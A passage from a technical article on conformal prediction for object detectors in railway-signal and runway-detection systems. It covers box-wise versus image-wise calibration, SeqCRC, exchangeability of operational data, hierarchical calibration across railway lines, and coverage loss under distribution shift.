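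Andéol and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the Bonferroni correction. That can't explain the last column, because the maximum score needs no correction and its expected coverage should be barely above 90%. DETR's 99% stands out, but a detector that finds few signals leaves few scores for calibration, and with a few dozen scores a deviation that large could be due to chance. The calibration and test images may also have differed.

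### The guarantee applies only to detected signals

YOLOv5m has the smallest boxes in the table, although as downloaded it had the lowest average precision of the three detectors. It predicts few boxes, but they are accurate. The signals it misses have no matched box, so they add no error to the calibration and don't count as failures in the test.

What the box-wise method guarantees is

$$P(\text{the enlarged box contains the signal} \mid \text{the detector found the signal}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

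If a detector finds 60% of signals and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, only 54% of all signals are inside a box. The guarantee covers only detected signals, so it would also hold for a detector that finds one signal in a hundred. An engineer could make the margins smaller by raising the confidence threshold, so that only the easiest signals remain. An assessor can conclude little from a margin calibrated this way without knowing the share of signals found at the same thresholds.

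The condition is also impossible to check in use. When a box appears on the screen, nobody yet knows whether it surrounds a signal or something else, like a platform lamp, and the 90% applies only to boxes around signals.

Most work on conformal object detection has this limitation, and Mukama lists it among the drawbacks of the copula method. Timans, Straehle and colleagues, at the Bosch Center for AI and the University of Amsterdam, extend the guarantee to objects that the detector found but misclassified. They first build a set of possible labels, then factor that uncertainty into the margins. Seferis, Burton and colleagues (2023) propose a procedure meant to account for missed objects as well as errors of location and class.

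### Counting the signals the detector missed

De Grancey and colleagues also have a method that treats the whole image as the example. There is then no need to match boxes one by one, and a missed signal counts against the detector. Andéol and colleagues applied it to the 41-line dataset, along with two looser criteria based on conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the criteria are:

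- *Hausdorff* (after a geometric distance): in at least 90% of images, the enlarged boxes entirely cover at least 75% of the signals. When an image has one, two or three signals, this means all of them.
- *Box recall*: on average over images, the share of signals not entirely covered is at most 10%.
- *Pixel recall*: on average over images, the share of the signals' area left outside the boxes is at most 10%.

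All three allow several predicted boxes to cover one signal between them. With additive margins, the average stretch was:

| Detector | Hausdorff | Box recall | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet, as downloaded | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| DETR, additional training | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| YOLOv5m, additional training | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| YOLOv5m and DETR, as downloaded | none | none | none |

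For a predicted box 20 pixels wide and 60 tall in a 1280 by 720 image, the DiffusionDet stretch of 1.56 gives a box of about 38 by 78 pixels, which is still usable by the next stage. A stretch of 3.22 gives about 93 by 133 pixels, and 9.83 gives about 321 by 361. Andéol and colleagues call the Hausdorff boxes unusable in practice. Yet all three versions met their targets almost exactly on the test images, with coverage of 90% under the Hausdorff criterion and average losses of 0.10 and 0.09 under the other two.

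The huge margins come from missed signals. If the detector draws a box around one signal and misses another 150 pixels away, the first box must stretch across the gap to cover the second. One such image can set the margin for all the others, because a slightly stricter error level can require covering one more missed signal, and the margin then jumps to reach it. Box recall reduces this effect because good results on other images can offset bad failures on difficult ones. Pixel recall also counts the part of a signal that a box covers, even if the box misses the rest.

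The ranking of the detectors is now reversed. YOLOv5m with additional training had the smallest boxes when only detected signals counted, but has the largest here. A stretch of 25.96 would enlarge the 20-by-60 box to nearly nine-tenths of the image's area.

For two detectors no margin was large enough. An image that contains signals but no predicted box has a loss of 1, and since there is no box to enlarge, the loss stays at 1 whatever the margin. With 1,914 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, conformal risk control allows a total loss of

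$$0.1 \times 1{,}915 - 1 = 190.5.$$

If the detector draws no boxes on 191 or more images that contain signals, the procedure has no solution, because the loss is too large even at the largest margin to meet the theorem's condition. This happened with YOLOv5m and DETR as downloaded, at a confidence threshold of 0.3. An engineer can see the failure because the calibration returns no margin, whereas box-wise calibration returned a plausible-looking margin for both detectors.

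Averaging the loss over all images can understate the loss on images that contain signals, because an image without signals has a loss of 0. The dataset has 1.03 signals per image on average, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so many images probably contain none. If 30% were empty, an average loss of 10% over all images would allow an average loss of 14% on the images with signals.

The three criteria also place no limit on the number of false positives, which are boxes drawn around things that are not signals. A false box can even reduce the loss if, once enlarged, it covers a signal the detector missed.

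### Tuning the detector before its boxes

Lowering the confidence threshold would keep more of a detector's boxes, but the 41-line study fixed the threshold at 0.3 in advance. In 2025, Andéol and colleagues published *sequential conformal risk control* (SeqCRC), which calibrates the threshold along with the margins and the labels.

The method has three parameters. The confidence parameter $\lambda^{\text{cnf}}$ keeps every box with a confidence score of at least $1 - \lambda^{\text{cnf}}$, so a larger value keeps more boxes. The localisation parameter $\lambda^{\text{loc}}$ is the margin. The classification parameter $\lambda^{\text{cls}}$ determines how many labels each box receives. The confidence parameter is set first because the other two depend on which boxes remain.

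For that first step, Andéol and colleagues need a loss that falls as the number of boxes grows. One option is a loss of 1 when there are fewer boxes than objects in the image, and 0 otherwise. A less strict option is the share of objects left without a box when boxes and objects are simply counted, so three boxes for four objects give a loss of 0.25. Neither loss depends on where the boxes are.

The difficulty is that the same calibration images serve twice. They determine the threshold, and the margin then depends on a threshold that was itself chosen to suit those images. The new image had no part in that choice, so it is no longer exchangeable with the others. Calibrating each step on separate images would avoid the problem but would halve the data. SeqCRC instead computes two values of the confidence parameter. With losses between 0 and 1, these are

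$$\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}} = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n\tilde R_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha^{\text{cnf}}\Big\}, \qquad \lambda_-^{\text{cnf}} = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n\tilde R_n(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha^{\text{cnf}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\tilde R_n(\lambda)$ is the largest of three average losses on the calibration set: the confidence loss, and the localisation and classification losses that would remain even with the widest margin and the longest list of labels. Including the last two losses ensures that the second step has a solution. $\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}}$ is calculated as if the new image had the worst possible loss, and $\lambda_-^{\text{cnf}}$ as if it had none. With 2,500 images and $\alpha^{\text{cnf}} = 0.02$, the total loss may be at most 49.02 for $\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}}$ and 50.02 for $\lambda_-^{\text{cnf}}$.

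The engineers calibrate the margin and the labels using $\lambda_-^{\text{cnf}}$, which keeps slightly fewer boxes, and run the detector with $\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}}$, which keeps slightly more. The argument follows the proof for conformal risk control and considers the threshold that would be chosen from all $n+1$ images, including the new one. This ideal threshold would lie between $\lambda_-^{\text{cnf}}$ and $\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}}$. If extra boxes never increase the loss, a margin large enough for the boxes kept under $\lambda_-^{\text{cnf}}$ is also large enough for the ideal choice. In use, the detector keeps at least as many boxes as the ideal choice and has at least as large a margin, so its loss is no higher. Since the expected loss of the ideal choice is at most the target, the detector's is too.

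**Theorem.** Suppose the calibration and test images are independent draws from one distribution, and the losses lie between 0 and 1, never increase in any of the parameters, are continuous from the right, and (for location and class) reach 0 at the largest parameter values. If $\alpha^{\text{loc}} \ge \alpha^{\text{cnf}} + \frac{1}{n+1}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^{\text{loc}}_{\text{test}}(\lambda_+^{\text{cnf}}, \lambda_+^{\text{loc}})\big] \le \alpha^{\text{loc}},$$

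and the same holds for classification.

The joint guarantee is that the expected value of the larger loss is at most the sum of the two error levels, $\alpha^{\text{tot}} = \alpha^{\text{loc}} + \alpha^{\text{cls}}$. Engineers may divide this total between location and class as the application requires, but they must do so before seeing the calibration data.

SeqCRC's guarantee assumes that the loss never rises when a lower threshold adds boxes. This assumption can fail because SeqCRC matches each object with its nearest box, by a measure that may not agree with the loss. It can therefore match an object with a new box that covers it less well than the previous one did, which raises the loss. Andéol and colleagues restore the guarantee with the same kind of upper bound as in conformal risk control, which makes the prediction sets larger. They also discard all boxes with a confidence below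 0.001, where the problem was worst.

### What the SeqCRC benchmark found

Andéol and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations of losses, matching rules and prediction sets on 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing. They concede that the independence assumption may not hold, because the images came from COCO's validation set, which the detectors' developers may have used to select their models.

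The measured losses were below their targets or very close to them. With a total error level of 10% (5% each for location and class, and 2% for confidence), the best stretch for DETR was 1.63 under a criterion like the Hausdorff one, 1.58 for box recall and 1.06 for pixel recall. The best label sets had an average of 1.04 labels. Those are impressively small, but they come from different configurations. The choice of matching rule decides which task benefits, as these results for DETR at the 10% level show:

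| Rule for matching objects to boxes | Stretch | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed to cover the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalised IoU, a common measure in object detection | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Matching each object to the nearest box often selects one with the wrong label, so the label set must grow to include the right one. Matching by label may select a box on the other side of the image. Only the mixture gives tolerable results for both boxes and labels, and it would still pass almost nine possible labels per object to the next stage. At a total error level of 20%, the mixture does much better, with a stretch of 1.04 and an average of 0.9 labels, which means that some boxes have no label at all. Many of the configurations produced boxes as large as the image or sets with dozens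 of labels.

In every row, the detector kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image. SeqCRC makes up for missed objects partly by drawing more boxes, and it does not limit how many are false. For a driver's aid, frequent false signals could be as unwelcome as a missed signal. Andéol and colleagues explain that precision rises and falls irregularly as the parameters change, and that the upper-bound trick generally fails for precision because the bound is too high from the start.

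The number of boxes and how much they must be enlarged both depend on the detector. At the 20% level, YOLOv8 needed 10.1 boxes per image under the gentler confidence loss, against 14.4 for DETR. But YOLOv8's boxes had to be stretched by a factor of at least 2.56, while DETR's hardly needed enlarging.

The benchmark also shows how much the margins depend on the annotators who draw the true boxes. COCO's annotators sometimes drew a box around each animal in a group and sometimes added one around the whole group. DETR learned to do this too, and in one image of two zebras it draws a third box around both. When the annotation is inconsistent and the detector is right, the calibration still records an error, and the margin grows to cover it. A carelessly drawn box around a railway signal would have the same effect.

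### Runways seen from the cockpit

Airbus and other companies are studying systems that guide a landing aircraft by camera. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) describes a system with three stages. A detector finds the runway and crops the image around it, a second network locates features such as the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position relative to the runway. If the crop shows fewer than three corners, the position is unreliable. If the crop is much too large, resizing it makes the corner locations less precise.

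IoU measures how closely the predicted box fits the true one, but not whether it contains the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues therefore add *intersection over area* (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, which equals 1 when the true box is completely covered. They use both measures in *conformal mAP*, a stricter version of mean average precision (mAP). mAP is the mean of the average precision for each class of object, and here there is only one class. In the conformal version, a predicted box counts as correct only if its IoU reaches the threshold, such as 0.5, and its IoA equals 1.

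They trained small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset that DEEL helped to build. LARD combines views generated with Google Earth and frames from videos of real landings. They then enlarged the predicted boxes with PUNCC, using the Bonferroni correction and an error level of 30%.

| Detector and margin | mAP (%) | Conformal mAP (%) | Coverage (%) | Stretch |
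|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | 96.88 | 0.77 | – | – |
| YOLOv5, additive | 92.67 | 56.86 | 77.1 | 1.16 |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 96.17 | 55.84 | 75.9 | 1.13 |
| YOLOv6, none | 98.13 | 1.31 | – | – |
| YOLOv6, additive | 95.09 | 55.75 | 75.7 | 1.13 |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 96.71 | 52.71 | 73.9 | 1.11 |

Before calibration, both detectors were nearly perfect by the usual measure, but their boxes almost never contained the whole runway, although they usually came close. A margin averaging 9 pixels per side raised YOLOv5's score from 0.77% to 56.86% when the box had to contain the whole runway. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged the scores over requirements ranging from 80% to 100% of the runway inside the box, YOLOv5 scored 46.92% without a margin and 80.73% with the additive one.

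Conformal mAP is well below coverage because, with one runway per image, a box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false positive and a missed runway. If 77% of boxes contain the whole runway, precision is about 0.77 and recall can't exceed about 0.77, so the combined score is near $0.77^2 = 0.59$.

Ordinary mAP fell because some enlarged boxes no longer fitted the runway closely enough. The additive margins for YOLOv5 add about 21 pixels to the width of a box and 14 to its height. With these margins, a perfect box of 200 by 100 pixels would have an IoU of 0.79. For a distant runway of 30 by 15 pixels, the IoU would be 0.30, and the box would count as wrong. Multiplicative margins are smaller for smaller runways, which probably explains why they reduced mAP less.

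Coverage exceeded the 70% target for all four versions. With an allowed failure rate of $\alpha/4 = 0.075$ for each side, coverage would be $0.925^4 = 73.2\%$ if the sides failed independently, so the excess is about what the Bonferroni correction would produce. But 70% is a low target for a landing aid, since it allows the box to cut off part of the runway in three out of ten detections. A stricter target would require larger boxes, which would be a problem for the smallest runways first.

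In the slides for their talk, Zouzou and colleagues say that they used 80% of LARD's 2,315 test images for calibration and the other 20%, about 460 images, for evaluation. With 460 images, sampling alone gives measured coverage a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the differences between the four versions may be due to chance. The paper also reports the conformal experiments on the remaining 20%, but it presents the mAP scores as results on the "Global Test Dataset". If that means all 2,315 images, four-fifths of them had already been used to set the margins. The paper lists the test set as a mixture of real and synthetic images, but the slides describe the evaluation as limited to synthetic data, so the coverage figures can't count as evidence about real cameras.

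In January 2024, DEEL researchers also tried a stronger guarantee on runways, using YOLOv5 and synthetic LARD images. Their method, risk-controlling prediction sets, adds the confidence parameter $\delta$ to account for an unlucky calibration set. They set $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and used error levels of 10%, 8%, 5% and 1%. They showed individual images with enlarged boxes, which illustrate the size of the boxes but do not test the error rate.

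Such a small $\delta$ is possible with enough images. With the largest calibration score as the threshold, an error level of 10% requires at least 132 matched boxes, and 1% requires 1,375. In a simulated regression problem, the same researchers calibrated on 10,000 points with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, and the intervals missed 4.1% of 10,000 new points, not far below the permitted 5%. But $\delta$ covers only the chance of an unlucky calibration sample from one distribution, so a risk of one in a million calculated on synthetic runways does not carry over to photographs taken from a real aircraft.

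## What exchangeability requires of operational data

A margin calibrated on synthetic runways holds for real approaches only if the real images are exchangeable with the synthetic ones, meaning that the same examples are equally likely to appear in any order. Exchangeable examples need not be independent. If someone draws two balls from an urn of three red and seven blue without putting the first one back, the probability of red then blue is 3/10 × 7/9 = 21/90, and the probability of blue then red is 7/10 × 3/9 = 21/90, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a red first ball lowers the chance of a second red from 3/10 to 2/9. If the person put each ball back before drawing again, the draws would be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which is a special case of exchangeability.

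Exchangeable examples can also depend on one another through a shared cause. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of picking one of two biased coins at random and tossing only that one. The coins have 30% and 70% probabilities of heads. The tosses are exchangeable, but early heads make later heads more likely because they suggest that the 70% coin was picked. By a theorem of de Finetti, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be described as picking one distribution at random and then drawing examples from it independently. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) therefore treats exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption as equivalent for infinite sequences. A detector that runs for years is closer to an infinite sequence than to the urn, so an applicant gains little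 by assuming exchangeability instead of i.i.d. data, and under either assumption the distribution must stay the same.

### Frames from the same journey

Exchangeability implies that every example has the same distribution and that any two examples are equally related, however far apart in time. Successive video frames break the second condition. A 90-minute video at 25 frames a second has 135,000 frames, and each looks almost identical to the next but quite unlike one from an hour later. Andéol and colleagues took their railway images from detections at least five seconds apart, so that different frames would not show the same signal. At 100 km/h a train covers about 140 metres in that time, so a signal visible from further away could still appear in two images.

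Engineers can make recorded frames exchangeable by drawing the calibration and test frames at random from the whole collection. The rank argument then holds for the test frames, however much neighbouring frames resemble each other, but it does not extend to future journeys, whose frames are not in the collection. Andéol and colleagues report how many images are in each part of their dataset and mention no separation by railway line. Their test coverage may therefore apply to other images of the same lines, but it is weaker evidence about new lines.

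A random split can also let training data leak into calibration. In Mendil and colleagues' basic example, the PUNCC library randomly assigns 80% of the examples to training and 20% to calibration. If frames from the same journey end up in both sets, the model trains on near-copies of the calibration images, and its calibration errors will tend to be smaller than its errors on a new journey. The team can prevent this by keeping all frames from a journey in the same set.

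Even widely spaced images from one journey share the weather, the camera and the state of the windscreen. If images come in groups of $m$ and the misses within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall miss rate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent images. The railway dataset averages 83 images per line. If the correlation within a line were a modest 0.1, the factor would be 9.2, and the 3,414 images would give an estimate of the miss rate about as precise as one from 371 independent images.

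### Forty-one lines or 3,414 images

The right sampling unit depends on where the system will run. If the railway wants to use the detector on lines that nobody has filmed, the unit is the line, and a new line must be exchangeable with the 41 in the dataset. Suppose each line provides one score, such as the error on one signal chosen at random. A finite threshold then requires

$$42\,(1-\alpha) \le 41 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha \ge \frac{1}{42} \approx 2.4\%.$$

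At $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 38th smallest of the 41 scores. Coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.95 for 1,000 independent images. More images from the same lines would not reduce this variation.

These figures assume that all 41 lines go into the calibration set, which leaves none for training or testing. In the version of the study with additional training, the 1,000 calibration images correspond to about 12 lines, and 12 scores can't support an error level below 1/13, or 7.7%. The count of 41 is also slightly too high, because a few lines share track near large Paris stations.

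All the videos come from one YouTube channel. If the uploader always mounted the camera in a similar way, the dataset contains only one camera set-up, and a single calibration score can't support an error level below 50%. An assessor would therefore want to know how the camera set-up on the train compares with the one used for the videos.

If the detector will run only on the 41 lines already filmed, the unit that must be exchangeable is the journey. The dataset has only one video for most lines, so it gives almost no information about how the same line looks on another day or in another season.

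### Calibration with groups

Statisticians have developed conformal methods for grouped data, such as several measurements on each patient. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, point out that an example from a new group is not exchangeable with the pooled data once any group contributes more than one example. One of their remedies is to draw one example at random from each group and calibrate on those. This is valid, but on the railway data it would discard 3,373 of the 3,414 images, and a different draw could give a quite different margin.

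Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep every example. They assume *hierarchical exchangeability*, which means that whole groups are exchangeable with one another and that the examples within each group are exchangeable too. Let $K$ be the number of calibration groups, $N_k$ the size of group $k$, and $S_{k,i}$ the score of its $i$-th example. Their method, *hierarchical conformal prediction* (HCP), takes the smallest threshold $T$ for which

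$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{number of scores } S_{k,1},\ldots,S_{k,N_k} \text{ at or below } T}{N_k} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Each group has the same total weight, so a line with 160 images counts as much as one with 40. Dividing by $K+1$ reserves one share for the new group, as if all its scores were infinite. With 41 lines and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin must cover 92.2% of a line's signals on average across the lines ($0.9 \times 42/41$). The left-hand side can't exceed 41/42, so the 2.4% limit remains even though the method uses all the images.

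HCP's coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no scores tie, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$, or 94.8% here. The guarantee applies to an image drawn at random from a new line, but coverage on a particular new line may still be well below 90%. Engineers can satisfy the condition within groups by shuffling each line's images, but shuffling doesn't make the lines exchangeable.

Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three of the methods from the 2018 paper in 500 simulated trials, with a target coverage of 80%. *CDF pooling* averages over the groups as HCP does but omits the reserve for the new group. *Double conformal* calibrates within each group and then across groups, using half the error level for each step.

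| Method | Coverage, 10 groups of 2 | Width, 10 groups of 2 | Coverage, 50 groups of 5 | Width, 50 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| CDF pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| One example per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With 50 groups, HCP and the single draw produce intervals of nearly the same average width, but the single draw's coverage varies more between trials. The standard errors that Lee and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points for the single draw and 3.1 for HCP. With only ten groups, the reserve makes HCP's intervals noticeably wider, but coverage falls below the target without it.

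A railway opening a new line might label a few images there before relying on the detector. HCP can't use them, because the team chooses how many to label, while the sizes of the other groups were determined differently. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by picking one of the larger old groups at random, assigning its size to the new group, and removing it from the calibration set. Half of the new line's images then help adapt the predictions to that line, and the other half join the calibration set. Coverage is again guaranteed to be at least $1-\alpha$, but the guarantee requires a group's size to be unrelated to its distribution. That is doubtful for railways, since a busy suburban line may have both more signals and more clutter around them. With enough images from the new line, the team could use ordinary conformal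 prediction on those images alone.

An average over lines may not satisfy an assessor who has to approve a single line. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) defines a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, predictions will cover at least a chosen share of the examples in a new environment. The rank argument can provide this guarantee if engineers compute the smallest margin that covers 90% of each line's signals, then take the 38th smallest of the 41 margins. With a probability of at least 90%, that margin covers at least 90% of the signals in a similar sample from a new line.

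### Simulated, ageing and filtered data

Training on synthetic images does not invalidate the margin, because the assumption of Andéol and colleagues covers only the calibration and test data. Calibrating on synthetic images breaks that assumption if the system will process real ones. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that their runway guarantees depend on calibration data that match the test conditions. LARD's real images are all in the test set, so a team could calibrate on them, treating each landing as a group. Calibrating on a mix of real and synthetic images isn't enough. If half the images are synthetic, 70% coverage overall could mean 90% on the synthetic images and 50% on the real ones.

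An ageing camera breaks exchangeability gradually, as its lens scratches or its sensor becomes noisier. Images from its fifth year are not exchangeable with calibration images from its first. A railway with many trains could calibrate on cameras of all ages, in the proportions found across the fleet. An image from a randomly chosen train would then be exchangeable with the calibration images as long as those proportions stayed the same, although coverage could still be lower for the oldest cameras. A team with a single new camera would need to recalibrate as the camera aged.

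Filtering calibration data for quality also breaks the assumption if the system processes every image in use. When a team discards blurred images, it removes some of the largest errors, and the margin becomes too small for an unfiltered stream. If the system applies the same fixed filter in operation, the images it accepts can be exchangeable with the calibration set, and the bound applies only to those images. The filter may use only information that the system has at the time. It can't exclude images because annotators disagree about where the signal is, since a train won't have their annotations.

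Andéol and colleagues used a filter of this kind to build the railway dataset. They ran a pretrained detector with a low threshold over the videos, extracted the frames it picked out, and annotated all the visible signals in them. A signal too faint for that detector would enter the dataset only if the detector picked up something else in the same frame. The dataset may therefore contain too few of the hardest signals, which would make the share of missed signals look smaller than it is.

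### Tuned thresholds, updated models and feedback

Tuning a detector's confidence threshold on the calibration set breaks exchangeability. A team can avoid this by using SeqCRC or separate tuning data. How much coverage is lost through reuse depends on how many options the team tries and how much data it has. Suppose a team calibrates 20 equally good versions of a detector at the 90% level and keeps the one with the smallest margin. If the versions' calibration errors are unrelated, the chosen version's expected coverage is about 88% with 1,000 calibration examples and about 84% with 99. Versions of one detector usually make similar errors, which would reduce the effect. The same problem arises when a team repeatedly retrains a model and recalibrates it on the same images until its margin looks narrow enough.

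Updating the model after calibration invalidates the old margin even if nothing else changes, because the stored scores are the old model's errors. The team can usually fix this with little effort by running the new model on the stored calibration images and computing a new threshold. This works only if the images still represent operating conditions and the team did not use them to train the new model or to decide whether to adopt it. A change to image compression or to the filter that removes duplicate boxes also counts as an update, because it changes the scores.

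Exchangeability also fails when the system's actions affect its later inputs. An aircraft that follows the detector's estimate of its position flies a slightly different path, so an error in one estimate changes the next image. Images from approaches flown by pilots do not include this effect. The team could freeze the whole system, including the margin, fly many approaches with it, and treat each approach as one example. A new approach in similar conditions would be exchangeable with those, and the team could measure how often the margin fails. If the team then changed the margin, the aircraft would fly differently and the recorded approaches would no longer represent it.

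### What statistical tests can refute

A *permutation test* can reveal some of these failures. Engineers list the calibration scores in the order they were recorded and calculate the correlation between each score and the next. They then shuffle the list 999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the scores are exchangeable, the recorded order is equivalent to one more shuffle, and its correlation has at most a 5% chance of being among the 50 highest of the 1,000, so a correlation that high is evidence against exchangeability.

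Other statistics can detect different departures from exchangeability. The difference between average errors in summer and winter can reveal a change over time, and the spread of average errors across lines can reveal grouping. Ramdas and colleagues construct a test for sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before, and prove that it eventually detects any such dependence.

No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If the first coin in a sequence has a different bias from all the others, the sequence is not exchangeable, but one toss is too little evidence to show it. Tests on small samples also miss larger differences. If the true miss rate is 10% in summer and 13% in winter, a standard test at the 5% significance level on 100 independent images from each season will detect the difference only about one time in ten.

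A test on one sequence also can't distinguish i.i.d. data from other exchangeable data. Someone who sees only the tosses of the 70% coin can't tell that the 30% coin might have been picked instead. Similarly, images from a single camera may pass every test even if another camera would produce much larger errors. The engineers can discover this only by collecting data from other cameras.

No test on past records can establish that they are exchangeable with future data. Two railways could have identical records up to today, with conditions staying the same on one while a new type of signal lamp comes into use on the other tomorrow. Any test on those records has the same chance of raising an alarm for both railways, so it provides no evidence about which one will change.

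Random sampling can guarantee exchangeability, but only within a population that already exists. A railway could store every image its trains take in a year, label 1,000 chosen at random, and obtain a valid bound for the rest of that year's images. To use the same bound the following year, it would have to argue that the lines, cameras and weather will be similar, and support this with operating limits and maintenance rules.

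## How coverage fails under distribution shift, and corrections made in advance

If a railway reuses last year's bound after conditions have changed, coverage can fall well below 90% even though the detector and its margin are the same. How far coverage falls and how to correct it both depend on what has changed.

### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its correct answer $y$ factors in two ways:

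$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. A wetter winter brings more foggy images, but the correct box for each image stays the same. The shift lowers coverage only if the model makes larger errors on the inputs that have become more common, so a new colour of ballast might make no difference.

In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Near a busy junction more signals are at stop, but a stop signal looks the same there as anywhere else.

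In *concept shift*, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For example, if a railway gave a new meaning to an existing combination of lamps, the correct label for a photograph of those lamps would change, and errors measured under the old meaning would be little help in predicting errors under the new one.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Fog makes images harder to read and may also delay trains, so that more signals are at stop. A new type of lamp is formally a covariate shift, but an extreme one, because the calibration set has no images of it.

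### From 5% fog to 40%

The detector whose boxes contained the signal in 92% of clear images and 52% of foggy ones had 90% coverage with 5% fog. Suppose it moves to a line where 40% of images are foggy, and that fog looks the same there. Coverage is now

$$0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.40 \times 0.52 = 0.552 + 0.208 = 0.76.$$

The miss rate has gone from 10% to 24%, although the detector is no worse in either kind of weather.

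An applicant who doesn't know the coverage in each kind of weather can still limit the damage with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ be the calibration distribution and $Q$ the operational one. Once the calibration set has fixed the margin, "the box contains the signal" is one such event, so its probability under $Q$ is at most $d_{TV}(P,Q)$ lower than under $P$. Averaging over calibration sets gives

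$$P(\text{the set contains the truth in operation}) \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the fog example, the event "the image is foggy" has probability 0.05 under $P$ and 0.40 under $Q$. No other event's probability differs by more, because the two distributions differ only in their proportions of foggy and clear images. The distance is therefore 0.35 and the guaranteed coverage is 55%.

Coverage fell by 14 points, rather than the 35 the bound allows, because it was only 40 points lower in fog than in clear weather, and $0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.14$. The loss can come much closer to the bound. A detector with 94.7% coverage in clear weather and zero in fog would also have had 90% coverage at calibration, but it would have 56.8% on the new line, a loss of about 33 points.

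The loss of coverage adds to the error level, which is a serious problem for strict targets. If $\alpha$ is 0.1%, a shift of 0.01 raises the guaranteed limit on misses elevenfold, to 1.1%.

Nobody can measure the total variation distance between two distributions of images reliably. If a new camera leaves a faint noise pattern in every image, the distance from the old camera's images is 1 and the bound is empty, even if the detector ignores the noise. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a version that depends on the scores instead, and that allows calibration examples to count unequally. The engineer gives each example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and takes as threshold the smallest $q$ for which

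$$\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} \tilde w_i \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \cdots + w_n}.$$

Coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big),$$

where $Z$ is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new example and the $i$-th swapped, and $R$ turns each sequence into its list of scores. If the examples are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights cost no coverage.

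For the fog example, this formula can give a weaker guarantee than the simple one. Swapping two independent examples changes the distribution at two positions, and Barber and colleagues bound the distance by $2d - d^2$. With $d = 0.35$ that is 0.58, which would guarantee only 32% coverage. The weights are useful when some calibration examples resemble the new one more than others do. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each reading, the coverage loss with 1,000 equally weighted past readings is at most 10 points. Making each reading count 1% less than the one after it lowers that limit to 2 points, but the margin then depends mostly on the last few hundred readings.

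Barber and colleagues tested this on the Australian electricity record that Mendil and colleagues also used, keeping only the morning readings. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the readings and repeated the test, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. Shuffling changes only the order of the readings, so the lost coverage came from their original order. This supports drift as an explanation for the runs of misses in the PUNCC test, although the two teams used different parts of the record.

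Giving more weight to recent errors requires correct answers to keep arriving during service. An applicant can set the corrections below before service begins, using knowledge of how conditions will differ.

### How much coverage classifiers lose on degraded images

Researchers usually measure the effect of shift on images with ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies artificial corruptions to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports results for prediction sets calibrated on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, including these:

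| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Labels per set | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 1.36 | 10.3% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 1.15 | 26.8% |

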